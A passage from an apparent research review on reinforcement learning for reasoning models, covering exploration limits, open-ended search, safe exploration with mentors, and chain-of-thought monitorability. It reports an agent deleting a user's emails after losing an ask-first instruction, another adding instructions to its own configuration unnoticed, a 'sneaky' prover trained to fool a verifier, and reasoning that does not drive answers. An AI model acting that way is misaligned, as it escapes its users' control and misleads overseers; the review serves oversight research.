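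The trained models also solved few problems that the base models could not. On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and the starting model had also solved 19 of them. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's abilities set the limit for current training of this kind. They add that the base model gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

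Imitation did raise the limit. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its base model however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on language differs from AlphaGo Zero's training because there are vastly more possible texts than moves in Go. A language model needs pre-training to produce anything sensible, but pre-training also keeps its attempts close to its training data. Most attempts that are very different from that data are nonsense and earn no reward.

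### Accuracy bought with variety

The loss of variety during training follows a regular pattern. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted this formula to their training runs:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

where R is the model's performance, H is its policy entropy, and a and b are constants. In effect, the model pays for performance with variety. Most of the exchange happens early. Across the eleven models that Cui and colleagues trained, entropy fell by 73 per cent in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, and the models made 76 per cent of their total gain in the same period.

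Once entropy reaches zero, the model has no variety left to trade for better performance. Since exp(0) is 1, its performance can't rise above b − a, and researchers can estimate this ceiling early in the run. Suppose a model scores 30 per cent when its entropy is 0.6 and 42 per cent when its entropy is 0.3. Solving for the constants gives a ≈ 25.4 and b ≈ 76.3, so the score should level off at about 51 per cent. Researchers can make this forecast without knowing which methods the model is learning.

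Entropy falls because the answers that earn rewards are mostly ones the model already favoured. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains that rewarding likely answers concentrates the probabilities further, while rewarding unlikely ones spreads them out. Cui and colleagues express this as the covariance between the probability of a choice and the change that training makes to it, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) tested an approximation of this idea using 44 stretches of training from 11 runs. The approximation correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of them, and its median error in the size of the change was 12.7 per cent.

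The ceiling depends partly on the training method, since it applies to training in which nobody intervenes to preserve entropy. Cui and colleagues slowed the loss of entropy by limiting how much the few tokens with the highest covariance could affect the updates. According to verl's *Recipe*, a user guide to the verl training software, their method beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 2.0 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 per cent with a 32-billion-parameter one.

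The formula shows that entropy and performance move together, which doesn't prove that preserving variety improves a model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that other researchers improved performance by deliberately reducing entropy. *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated, and others in which low entropy was a sign of useful progress. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its answers were as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems when both had many attempts. Random variation in wording evidently does not bring back a method that training has made rare.

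The loss of variety also makes the model harder to supervise. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that the steeper the fall in entropy, the less accurate the model's confidence tended to be. A supervisor who relies on that confidence to decide which answers to check would then miss more errors.

### Solving tasks the starting model always failed

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than select from what a model could already do. "Grokking" is researchers' name for a sudden improvement after long training with little visible progress.

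To make sure the task was not in the model's pre-training data, the researchers adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for it and wrote new puzzles. In one family of puzzles, the model had to write a program that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

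Ordinary training, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, did not improve the model. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of tests each program passed. It improved for about 100 steps and stalled, with fewer than 1 per cent of its programs fully correct. They then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more steps before rising sharply, and the final model solved every test puzzle.

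Even with this result, the starting model may have had a small chance of success, since 12,800 failures are compatible with an average success rate of up to about 1 in 4,000. But an ability that never appears in 12,800 attempts has no practical use, and after training the model had it reliably. Calling this "bringing out" an existing ability would make the phrase apply to almost anything a model could learn.

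Sun and colleagues' result also depended on help. People had to write tests that gave failed programs partial credit according to how close they were to working. In another experiment, practice on easier puzzles replaced partial credit. Practice on recognising patterns of colours prepared the model for the target puzzles, but practice on equally difficult puzzles about reading the colours as numbers did not. On a harder family of puzzles, the model never produced a complete solution, even with partial credit.

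The new skills transferred unevenly. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It learned to combine skills it had practised separately, such as handling a rotating container and a moving one, and its success rate on some of these combinations rose from almost zero to between 60 and 70 per cent. But its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding a path that repeats perfectly.

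An evaluator who tested the Manufactoria model during the 450-step plateau would have concluded that it could barely do the task. The score was all-or-nothing, so it may have hidden some steady improvement, as Schaeffer and colleagues found for other sudden jumps. The share of tests passed might have given earlier warning, but only to someone already measuring that skill.

### Discovery first, then sharpening

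Yue and colleagues' largest model had 32 billion parameters. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied zero RL to a base model with a trillion parameters, using groups of 16 attempts. Early in training, pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing.

Tang and colleagues interpret this as two phases: the model first discovers ways of reasoning it had not shown before, then learns to use them reliably. If they are right, researchers who compare only the start and end of training could miss the change between phases. Yue and colleagues saw no such rise in their 7-billion-parameter model, but after the start of training they did not measure again until step 150. A short discovery phase could have ended by then, or a smaller model may not have one.

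The early rise in pass@1024 may also come from the model finishing more of its answers and formatting them correctly, rather than gaining new abilities. Training rewarded correct formatting and gradually raised the maximum answer length from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. A base model able to solve a problem can still fail all 1,024 attempts if it doesn't finish its answer or present it properly. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that models scored near zero on an exam because they had not learned to answer multiple-choice questions.

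Even Tang and colleagues describe the new ways of reasoning as "dormant" in the base model until training brings them out. They write that reinforcement learning can't supply mathematical concepts or proof techniques that were absent from pre-training.

The training achieved much more with a larger model. The trillion-parameter model reached 89 per cent on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 steps, while a 104-billion-parameter version reached 72 per cent after 5,200. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's broader knowledge, which gives it more to draw on when it explores.

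The researchers also compared four training methods on the smaller model. With the two that gave extra weight to unlikely tokens, the number of groups in which every attempt failed fell faster than with ordinary GRPO, and the models improved sooner. These two methods were also more prone to unstable training and a collapse in entropy. Without a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model, training eventually broke down. Pushing a model to explore its less likely options therefore made training less stable, and the researchers had to limit the exploration to keep training going.

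### What changes inside an answer

Pass@k shows which problems a model can solve but not what training changed in its answers. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied this by having a base model and its trained version write answers together. The 4-billion-parameter base model solved 10.0 per cent of 120 AIME problems with one attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 19.3 per cent.

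At each step, the combined system compares the token each model ranks highest. It samples randomly from the base model as usual unless the two tokens differ, in which case it uses the trained model's choice. The top-ranked tokens differed at about 4 per cent of positions, or roughly 250 per average answer. Using the trained model's choice only at those positions raised accuracy to 18.4 per cent, achieving 90.5 per cent of the gain from training.

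A borrowed token also affects everything the base model writes after it. The base model's answers averaged 3,248 tokens and the combined system's 6,217, nearly as long as the trained model's. The base model could evidently write most of a good solution once something else made certain decisions for it.

Some of those decisions are surprisingly simple. The trained model usually began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word, with no other help, raised its accuracy to 13.2 per cent, an increase about a third as large as the gain from training. The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 percentage points.

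Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce the later gain with fixed rules. The trained model wrote "Wait" much more often than the base model, usually before checking its work. When the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" according to a simple rule, its accuracy fell to 4.5 per cent. In a sample of successful answers, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens that changed the text were ordinary words, and only a small share were words such as "Wait". The trained model had learned something about which word to use at a particular point in a solution, which can't be worked out from a list of the words it uses more often.

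In selecting answers, reinforcement learning uses information from the verifier that the base model's probabilities don't contain. If training only made the base model's most probable answers more likely, a method that did the same without rewards should work too. Zhang and colleagues tried one called power sampling, which favours whole answers to which the base model already gives a high probability. It raised accuracy from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent on an easier mathematics test, where reinforcement learning reached 84.4 per cent, and brought no consistent gain on the AIME.

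The combined system also avoided much of the loss of variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5 per cent of the AIME problems, against 61.4 per cent for the trained model and 61.6 per cent for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. A mix of whole answers from the two models, set to match the combined system's accuracy on a single attempt, solved 61.5 per cent. The combined system takes a lot of compute, because both models have to run for every token.

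Yue and colleagues found that trained models solved fewer problems than base models when both had many attempts, which suggested that training had added nothing to what the base model could solve. Zhang and colleagues' result complicates that conclusion. They found that the trained model's choices could be useful even when the model itself had become too repetitive to benefit fully from them. They do not claim that training created solutions the base model could never have written.

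### When exploration adds something

A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so strictly speaking, no solution is entirely new to it. The practical question is whether the model would produce the solution in a realistic number of attempts.

Suppose a proof has ten steps and a model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 10 billion attempts, so training that rewards only finished proofs will almost never have a success to reinforce. If a checker rewards each correct step instead, training might raise the success rate for each step to 90 per cent, and the model would then complete the proof about 35 per cent of the time. It could already do every step sometimes, but its ability to prove the theorem is, for practical purposes, new.

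When a base model already succeeds sometimes and training rewards only correct final answers, exploration mostly selects among solutions the model can already produce. Most of Yue and colleagues' experiments were of this kind. Exploration adds more when training guides the model from what it can do to what it can't yet do, such as through partial credit, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment, or a series of related tasks of increasing difficulty.

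A few worked examples can serve the same purpose. Cai and colleagues tested five models and found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points, though results varied widely. One model rose from 12.2 to 36.7 per cent on the 2025 AIME, while another fell from 73.6 to 55.4 per cent on an easier test. The researchers then ran three rounds of training. In each, they found the problems at the edge of a model's ability, had it imitate a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and continued with reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts at a problem, the new models solved 226. They also failed in 38 cases where the base models had succeeded, which left 350 unsolved in total.

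Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effect of examples from the effect of exploration. They used Q, a programming language for financial databases that is rare in training data. Their starting model solved none of the test problems, and only 0.4 per cent with worked examples in its prompt. Reinforcement learning without examples reached 5.0 per cent, even with partial credit. When the researchers put examples in half of the training prompts at first and gradually removed them, the model reached 26.3 per cent with no examples at test time, so most of the gain required both examples and exploration.

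These findings affect how well a developer can forecast the results of reinforcement learning by testing the base model. In Yue and colleagues' main training run, the base model's pass@256 was 67 per cent on the training problems, while the trained model's pass@1 was only 42.5 per cent. A developer could test for a dangerous skill in the same way, by giving the base model hundreds of attempts and treating any success as something that training might make reliable. A success would be a useful warning, but a failure would be much weaker evidence of safety if the later training will include partial credit, a teacher's examples or a series of related tasks. Sun and colleagues' model failed all 12,800 attempts before training, so it would have seemed safe by this test, but it later solved every puzzle.

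## Is unpredictability part of what open-ended exploration means?

The skill that Sun and colleagues' model gained was hard to foresee, but better tests might have given some warning. Some researchers go further and argue that open-ended search, which has no fixed end goal, has to surprise people, because if people could foresee what it produces, it would not be open-ended. If they are right, better forecasting can't remove the conflict with oversight.

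### A definition based on prediction errors

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argue that an AI able to outperform people at a wide range of tasks would have to be open-ended, and they give the term an exact definition. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as inventions, theorems or successive versions of a game-playing program. An observer studies the first t of them and then predicts a later one, number T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's expected error. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

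- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is an artifact T′ still further on with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). An observer who stops studying at t will always find something harder to predict later.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Studying more of the series makes any later artifact easier to predict.

Suppose an observer tries to predict the products of four workshops. These invented error scores illustrate the two conditions:

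| Workshop | 12th product, after seeing 10 | 20th product, after seeing 10 | 20th product, after seeing 15 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each invention builds on the one before | 2 | 10 | 5 | Open-ended |
| Repeats a kettle, a lamp and a clock | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not novel |
| Rolls a die to pick one of six designs | 4 | 4 | 4 | Not novel |
| Keeps switching to stranger, unrelated products | 2 | 10 | 10 | Not learnable |

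The last two workshops are both random, but they fail for different reasons. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a television showing static, where an observer can learn the odds of each pattern, and after that nothing on the screen is harder to predict than anything else. If someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, the observer may keep being surprised, but the old channels don't help predict the next one.

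Whether a system is open-ended therefore depends on who is watching. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs surprising and learns from them, a mouse learns nothing, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight is never surprised. Whether a system qualifies also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off.

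This definition guarantees unpredictability only for an observer who stops learning. In the first workshop, the error in predicting product T after seeing every product up to t is T − t. Someone who has seen every earlier product therefore predicts the next with an error of 1, whether it is the 20th or the 100th. An error of T − t/2 would also meet both conditions, but the same observer's error would then grow from 10.5 for the 20th product to 50.5 for the 100th. The definition therefore leaves open whether a supervisor who keeps watching can keep up, though it does rule out relying indefinitely on a single assessment made at the start.

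Hughes and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty for oversight and call open-ended systems "increasingly unpredictable by design". They also argue that a system whose products people can no longer understand has stopped being open-ended for people, because it fails the learnability condition. On their view, a useful open-ended system has to keep its products understandable to human observers. This gives developers a reason to want understandable products but doesn't guarantee that they will get them.

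### Steering through indirect incentives

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether anyone can steer such a search. They distinguish three things that can come apart:

- The ideal objective is what the experimenter really wants, which normally includes avoiding harm.
- The explicit incentives are what the search actually rewards.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents come to pursue, if the search produces agents that can themselves learn.

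In ordinary training, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the ideal objective. A developer who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is more like a guess about which pressures will eventually lead to something valuable. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this by treating biological evolution as if its ideal objective were beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection with intelligence. Humans then developed their own incentives, such as hunger and sexual desire, which helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. But people now use birth control, and in rich countries more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

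An experimenter who wants a different result can change only the explicit incentives, and those changes affect the agents only through a long history of competition and chance. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the experimenter to the regulator of an economy rather than the designer of a product. They expect this indirect control to make safety harder to achieve than in ordinary training.

They don't see every gap between the levels as a fault. Much of what people value, including love, justice and creativity, came from humans pursuing more than reproduction. AI safety researchers usually try to make an AI's incentives match human ones, while open-endedness researchers may hope that agents will outgrow the incentives that produced them. However, agents could also outgrow those incentives in harmful ways, and biological evolution provides only one example of human-level intelligence from which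 to judge the odds.

Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share every finding. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other. The second society would probably make much slower progress, but the first might also discover and publish better ways to build biological or nuclear weapons. The comparison illustrates a trade-off between progress and safety, but it doesn't show how much progress a society must give up to be safer, since many arrangements are possible between these extremes. Ecoffet and colleagues mention one from software security, where researchers who find a flaw try to disclose it responsibly.

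Attempts to steer biological evolution have had mixed results. People bred wolves into dogs, and experimenters bred tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did serious ecological damage without reducing the problem they were meant to solve. One difference is that breeders choose which animals reproduce in each generation, and nobody could do this for the toads once they were released.

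Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments to measure how predictable open-ended search is. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould asked whether human-level intelligence would appear again if evolution started over, and argued that it probably wouldn't. Nobody can rerun evolution on Earth, but a researcher can pause a computer search after a fixed time, make several copies, and continue each with a different random seed. If the copies produce similar things, chance matters little from that point on. If they diverge, even complete knowledge of the search so far would not be enough to predict where it goes.

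A second experiment would test control directly by specifying an ideal objective exactly and training a controller to choose explicit incentives that lead the search towards it. This would leave out the hard problem of putting human wishes into code, but it would show whether the search can be steered towards a known objective. Ecoffet and colleagues say much of the existing evidence is inconclusive, including on whether the tension between creativity and control can be resolved, and they make few confident recommendations.

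### Exploring where some mistakes are permanent

Exploring thoroughly also conflicts with surviving, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved mathematically in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake, but they dropped that assumption. They studied agents that are "asymptotically optimal", meaning that in any environment a computer could simulate, the agent's expected future reward approaches the best obtainable from its current position. This standard is lenient, since an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if nothing it could do would get it out.

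Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, such an agent will either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

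The proof relies on the agent having to try everything. Suppose it has carried out some plan many times without benefit. There is still a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which one more attempt brings the maximum reward for ever. An agent that must do well in every possible environment can't ignore this one, so it tries again, and it never stops for good. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most

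(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 risk of failure, the chance of no failures is about 37 per cent after 1,000 attempts and less than 1 in 20,000 after 10,000.

The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no way to get almost the maximum reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. The result holds even without this assumption for the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent keeps having opportunities to destroy itself and cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. It does not specify when the disaster would happen.

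The theorem shows that, where some mistakes are permanent, no learner can be guaranteed both to eventually find the best course of action in every environment and to stay safe. No language model comes close to the exploration that the first guarantee requires. Models trained with verifiable rewards tend to abandon rare methods early, so the theorem doesn't imply that their training will end in disaster.

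A sensible agent may therefore choose to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent with two actions. The first always earns 0.5, while the second may earn nothing forever or start earning 1 at some unknown time. At the start, the agent thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the second action already earns 1, and trying it once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the action fails at step 100, the chance that it will ever earn 1 is only 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent sticks to the first action and may never learn whether the second would have earned more.

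### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action it currently rates best. They proved that Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero.

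Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares, where some squares dispensed rewards and others were traps that deducted 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps and earned more than the mentor. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee explores safely if its mentor is safe, but they don't guarantee that the agent is safe overall, because it could still walk into a trap while doing what it wrongly believes is best.

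*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) addresses this gap by making an agent pessimistic about what it doesn't know. With high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing any kind of event that has never happened before, while still performing at least as well as its mentor, and nobody has to define which events are bad. But the agent is practical only when the set of possible worlds it considers is very simple, and avoiding anything unprecedented is close to the opposite of open-ended search.

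Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent must either constantly ask a mentor for help or, in the worst case, be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a set that is simple enough to learn, the agent can become almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

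Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this result to agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid disaster, in a world where they may never see the same situation twice. Before acting, the agent checks whether the mentor has shown it the same action in a similar enough situation. If not, it asks. The guaranteed limit on the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to

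T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would require questions on about 3 per cent of steps with one dimension, 53 per cent with ten and 93 per cent with a hundred. The method also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. Its designers say it isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that giving the agent some examples at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions.

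These results show that agents can learn without disaster, even where some mistakes are permanent. However, they do so by giving up much of their freedom to explore. Mentee did better than its mentor by making better use of what the mentor's exploration revealed. An agent that leaves exploration to its mentor may never find the best method if it is one no mentor would try.

### Should safety come before deployment?

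Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that researchers must address the risks of open-ended AI before anyone deploys it on a large scale. They adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition and conclude that unpredictability is built into such systems. Their main concern is that a safety assessment goes out of date. They define the risk of a future artifact as

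Rₜ = E[harm | what the observer knows at time t]

and call the artifact acceptable if Rₜ is below a chosen limit. A system may pass because its next few products are below the limit, while products much further on are above it.

The formula describes how an assessment can fail, but it doesn't show that assessments of open-ended systems will fail. The novelty condition concerns prediction errors, not harm. A system could keep surprising mathematicians with ever stranger proofs without harming anyone. To show danger, one must add the premise that the observer can't predict the harmful features in particular. Sheth and colleagues similarly concede that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a failure of alignment, the match between a system's behaviour and human values.

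They also contrast open-ended systems with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives people some basis for prediction. But AlphaGo, one of Hughes and colleagues' main examples of an open-ended system, had a fixed reward for winning. So by the definition both papers use, a system can be open-ended in its methods while its goal stays the same.

Sheth and colleagues take their examples from agents that are only partly open-ended. An agent built with the OpenClaw software began deleting a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first, and the user could not stop it remotely. The agent's memory and the means of stopping it had failed, but the agent had not needed to invent anything new. In a case closer to their argument, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two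 weeks later. Tests run before the first night could not have been relied on to show how the agent would behave afterwards.

The paper also describes a three-way trade-off in which improving any two of speed, novelty and safety makes the third worse. As an example, Sheth and colleagues report that OpenClaw gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its collection of add-on skills. This shows that growth can outpace security, but not that every design must face this trade-off.

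Their practical demands are milder than the title suggests. They want regulators to require audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems, and they accept freer exploration in art and games than in medicine or robotics. They answer the objection that caution could slow valuable research by saying they don't want broad limits on development.

### Predicting the result without predicting the moves

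Nobody can predict every move of a chess program that plays better than they do, because anyone who could would play equally well. But it is easy to predict that the program will beat an amateur. If it wins 99 per cent of such games, a forecaster who always gives it a 99 per cent chance will have a Brier score of about 0.01, close to the perfect score of 0.

Hughes and colleagues' definition allows for this difference, because the observer decides what to predict. They describe an observer who knows the perfect strategy for Go and measures only how often each version of the program AlphaZero wins against that strategy. This observer never finds a new version novel, however unusual its moves are. Unpredictable methods can therefore produce predictable results, as Zhou and colleagues' standard of predictability requires.

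Being able to predict a result isn't enough to control it, and isn't always necessary. An amateur can foresee losing to a chess program and still be unable to prevent it. The people who bred tame foxes didn't need to know what each cub would be like, because they could choose which ones to breed from. Unpredictable results make a system hard to control mainly when they take effect before anyone can inspect them, or when nobody can undo their effects.

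Forecasts of results also have limits. They are easiest when the goal is fixed and the tests resemble real use. Hughes and colleagues cite researchers who searched for weaknesses in reimplementations of AlphaZero and found ways to beat these systems at Go that even amateurs could learn. A forecast based on games against ordinary strong players would have been badly wrong about games against an amateur who had learned one of these methods.

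A search without a fixed goal has no equivalent of winning, so someone has to choose which result to forecast, such as whether any product will exceed a stated limit on harm. Ecoffet and colleagues' replay experiments could test whether that result is predictable. Suppose researchers run 20 copies of a search and get 20 very different sets of inventions, none of which exceeds the limit. The inventions would be unpredictable, but the safety result would be the same every time. Those 20 safe runs would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent. Researchers would also learn little from them about longer searches, which by the novelty condition will eventually produce something harder to predict.

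## Does free exploration make a model's reasoning harder to audit?

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, partly because it mixed English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing to the several languages in the base model's training text. The reward did not penalize it.

This matters to auditors because reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than watching its actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*.

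### The price of keeping to one language

The language reward that DeepSeek-AI added for DeepSeek-R1 is a simple share:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. A correct solution with 70 per cent of its words in English then earns 1.7, while a wrong solution entirely in English earns 1. If all 16 attempts at a question are correct, their scores differ only because of language. The training method divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so even a small difference has a large effect. If half the attempts are 98 per cent English and half are 100 per cent, their weights are −1 and +1.

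DeepSeek-AI tested the effect of this reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model mixed languages more and more as training went on without the reward, but kept steadily to one language with it. The reward left performance in mathematics about the same and made it worse in programming. The company describes the loss as slight, without giving a figure, and accepted it because people prefer readable output.

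That is a small loss, but the reward improves readability only a little. It counts words without checking whether they make sense, so a solution in perfect English that skipped every important step would get the maximum reward. The test model was also about a hundredth the size of R1, so the loss for the full model may have been different.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

An earlier experiment aimed for legibility, meaning reasoning that is clear and easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained three kinds of model in repeated rounds:

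1. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept.
3. A "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier would accept.

Without the sneaky prover, the verifier might have learned to accept anything that looked like a careful solution. During training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. The researchers then had people check solutions under a time limit. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as the provers' training went on, so writing for a small model also made the text clearer to humans. But they judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately. Training can therefore make text more convincing without making it more correct, depending on which of the two it rewards.

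Training for legibility may have limited the helpful prover's accuracy even though that accuracy rose, because a prover trained only to be correct might have improved more. Suppose a prover can solve 80 of 100 problems by simple methods and another 15 only by methods too difficult for the verifier to follow. Training for correctness alone could bring it to 95. Training it to convince the verifier would do little to reward the harder methods, so it may stay near 80. The loss of accuracy should therefore grow as the gap in ability between prover and verifier widens, and an auditor of a very capable model would face a wide gap.

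### Shorter reasoning from a larger model

Ring-Zero, the trillion-parameter model that learned to reason by zero RL, seems to be evidence that reasoning can be made readable without making it less accurate. Tang and colleagues first found that scaling up this training produced poorly structured text full of redundant steps. They then added a compression stage, in which the model answered each question several times and the researchers kept the shortest correct answer. They had the model identify and cut redundant passages, then trained the original base model to imitate what was left. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose from 84.2 to 88.1 per cent at this stage, and further reinforcement learning raised it to 92.5.

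The researchers compared the resulting reasoning with that of four other strong models in three ways, or with DeepSeek-R1's where they tested its value for teaching:

| Quality | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A language model compared pairs of solutions to 90 AIME problems | It preferred Ring-Zero's by a wide margin against all four models |
| Brevity | Average length on problems that all five models solved | 6,368 tokens, less than half the length of the others |
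| Value for teaching | A 32-billion-parameter model imitated the solutions | 78.4 per cent from 100,000 examples, compared with 72.6 from 800,000 of DeepSeek-R1's |

The clarity result is the most relevant to auditors but the least certain, since the judge was a language model. Tang and colleagues infer that human readers would also find the text easier to follow, but a model may prefer different writing from a person who has to find a mistake. The teaching result may partly reflect Ring-Zero's greater skill at mathematics. Because the other four models came from different developers, the comparison can't separate the effect of scale from that of compression.

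Tang and colleagues report that the trillion-parameter model began to divide its work under labels such as "Step 1" and "Step 2", although no reward required it. Free exploration can therefore lead to clearer text as well as to mixed languages. An auditor may still want some of what compression removes, such as an approach the model tried and abandoned.

### Readable text that the answer does not depend on

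Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for using a chain of thought to oversee a model:

- the model writes out its reasoning, and needs to do so for complex problems;
- people can read the text;
- the text reflects the computation that produced the answer;
- a monitor, usually another model, can recognise harmful behaviour from it;
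- reading it adds something to watching the model's actions.

Rewarding a model for its final answer does not directly train it to write reasoning that reflects its computation. Two attempts that reach the same correct answer earn the same reward, even if one depended on its written steps and the other would have reached that answer without them.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how often this matters. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answer. To find out whether the answer depended on the reasoning, they cut the reasoning off at each token and made the model answer at once. Their measure is

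causal importance = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, pₖ is the probability the model gives to its answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is the probability after all of them. JS stands for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart.

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 at the start of its reasoning and 0.95 at the end. With natural logarithms, the reasoning's causal importance is at most about 0.005, so the reasoning hardly mattered. If the probability instead stays at 0.10 for the first four-fifths of the reasoning and then jumps to 0.95, the causal importance is about 0.34.

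Yu and colleagues also measured sufficiency, or whether the text contains enough information for someone else to reach the answer. They removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counted as sufficient if the second model gave the same answer both times. This test is lenient, because reasoning can pass it with some steps missing.

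Training reduced causal importance on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which suggests that the model had effectively settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. On a matrix-rearranging task, for example, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On geometry problems, however, the model wrote out the slopes and equations it used, which someone else could check.

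The most likely explanation is that the model didn't need written reasoning for many of these puzzles. Where both scores ended low, training the model to answer directly, with no reasoning, gave similar or better accuracy. Similarly, someone who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 can still write out a correct addition that reaches 56, but checking the addition wouldn't show how they got the answer.

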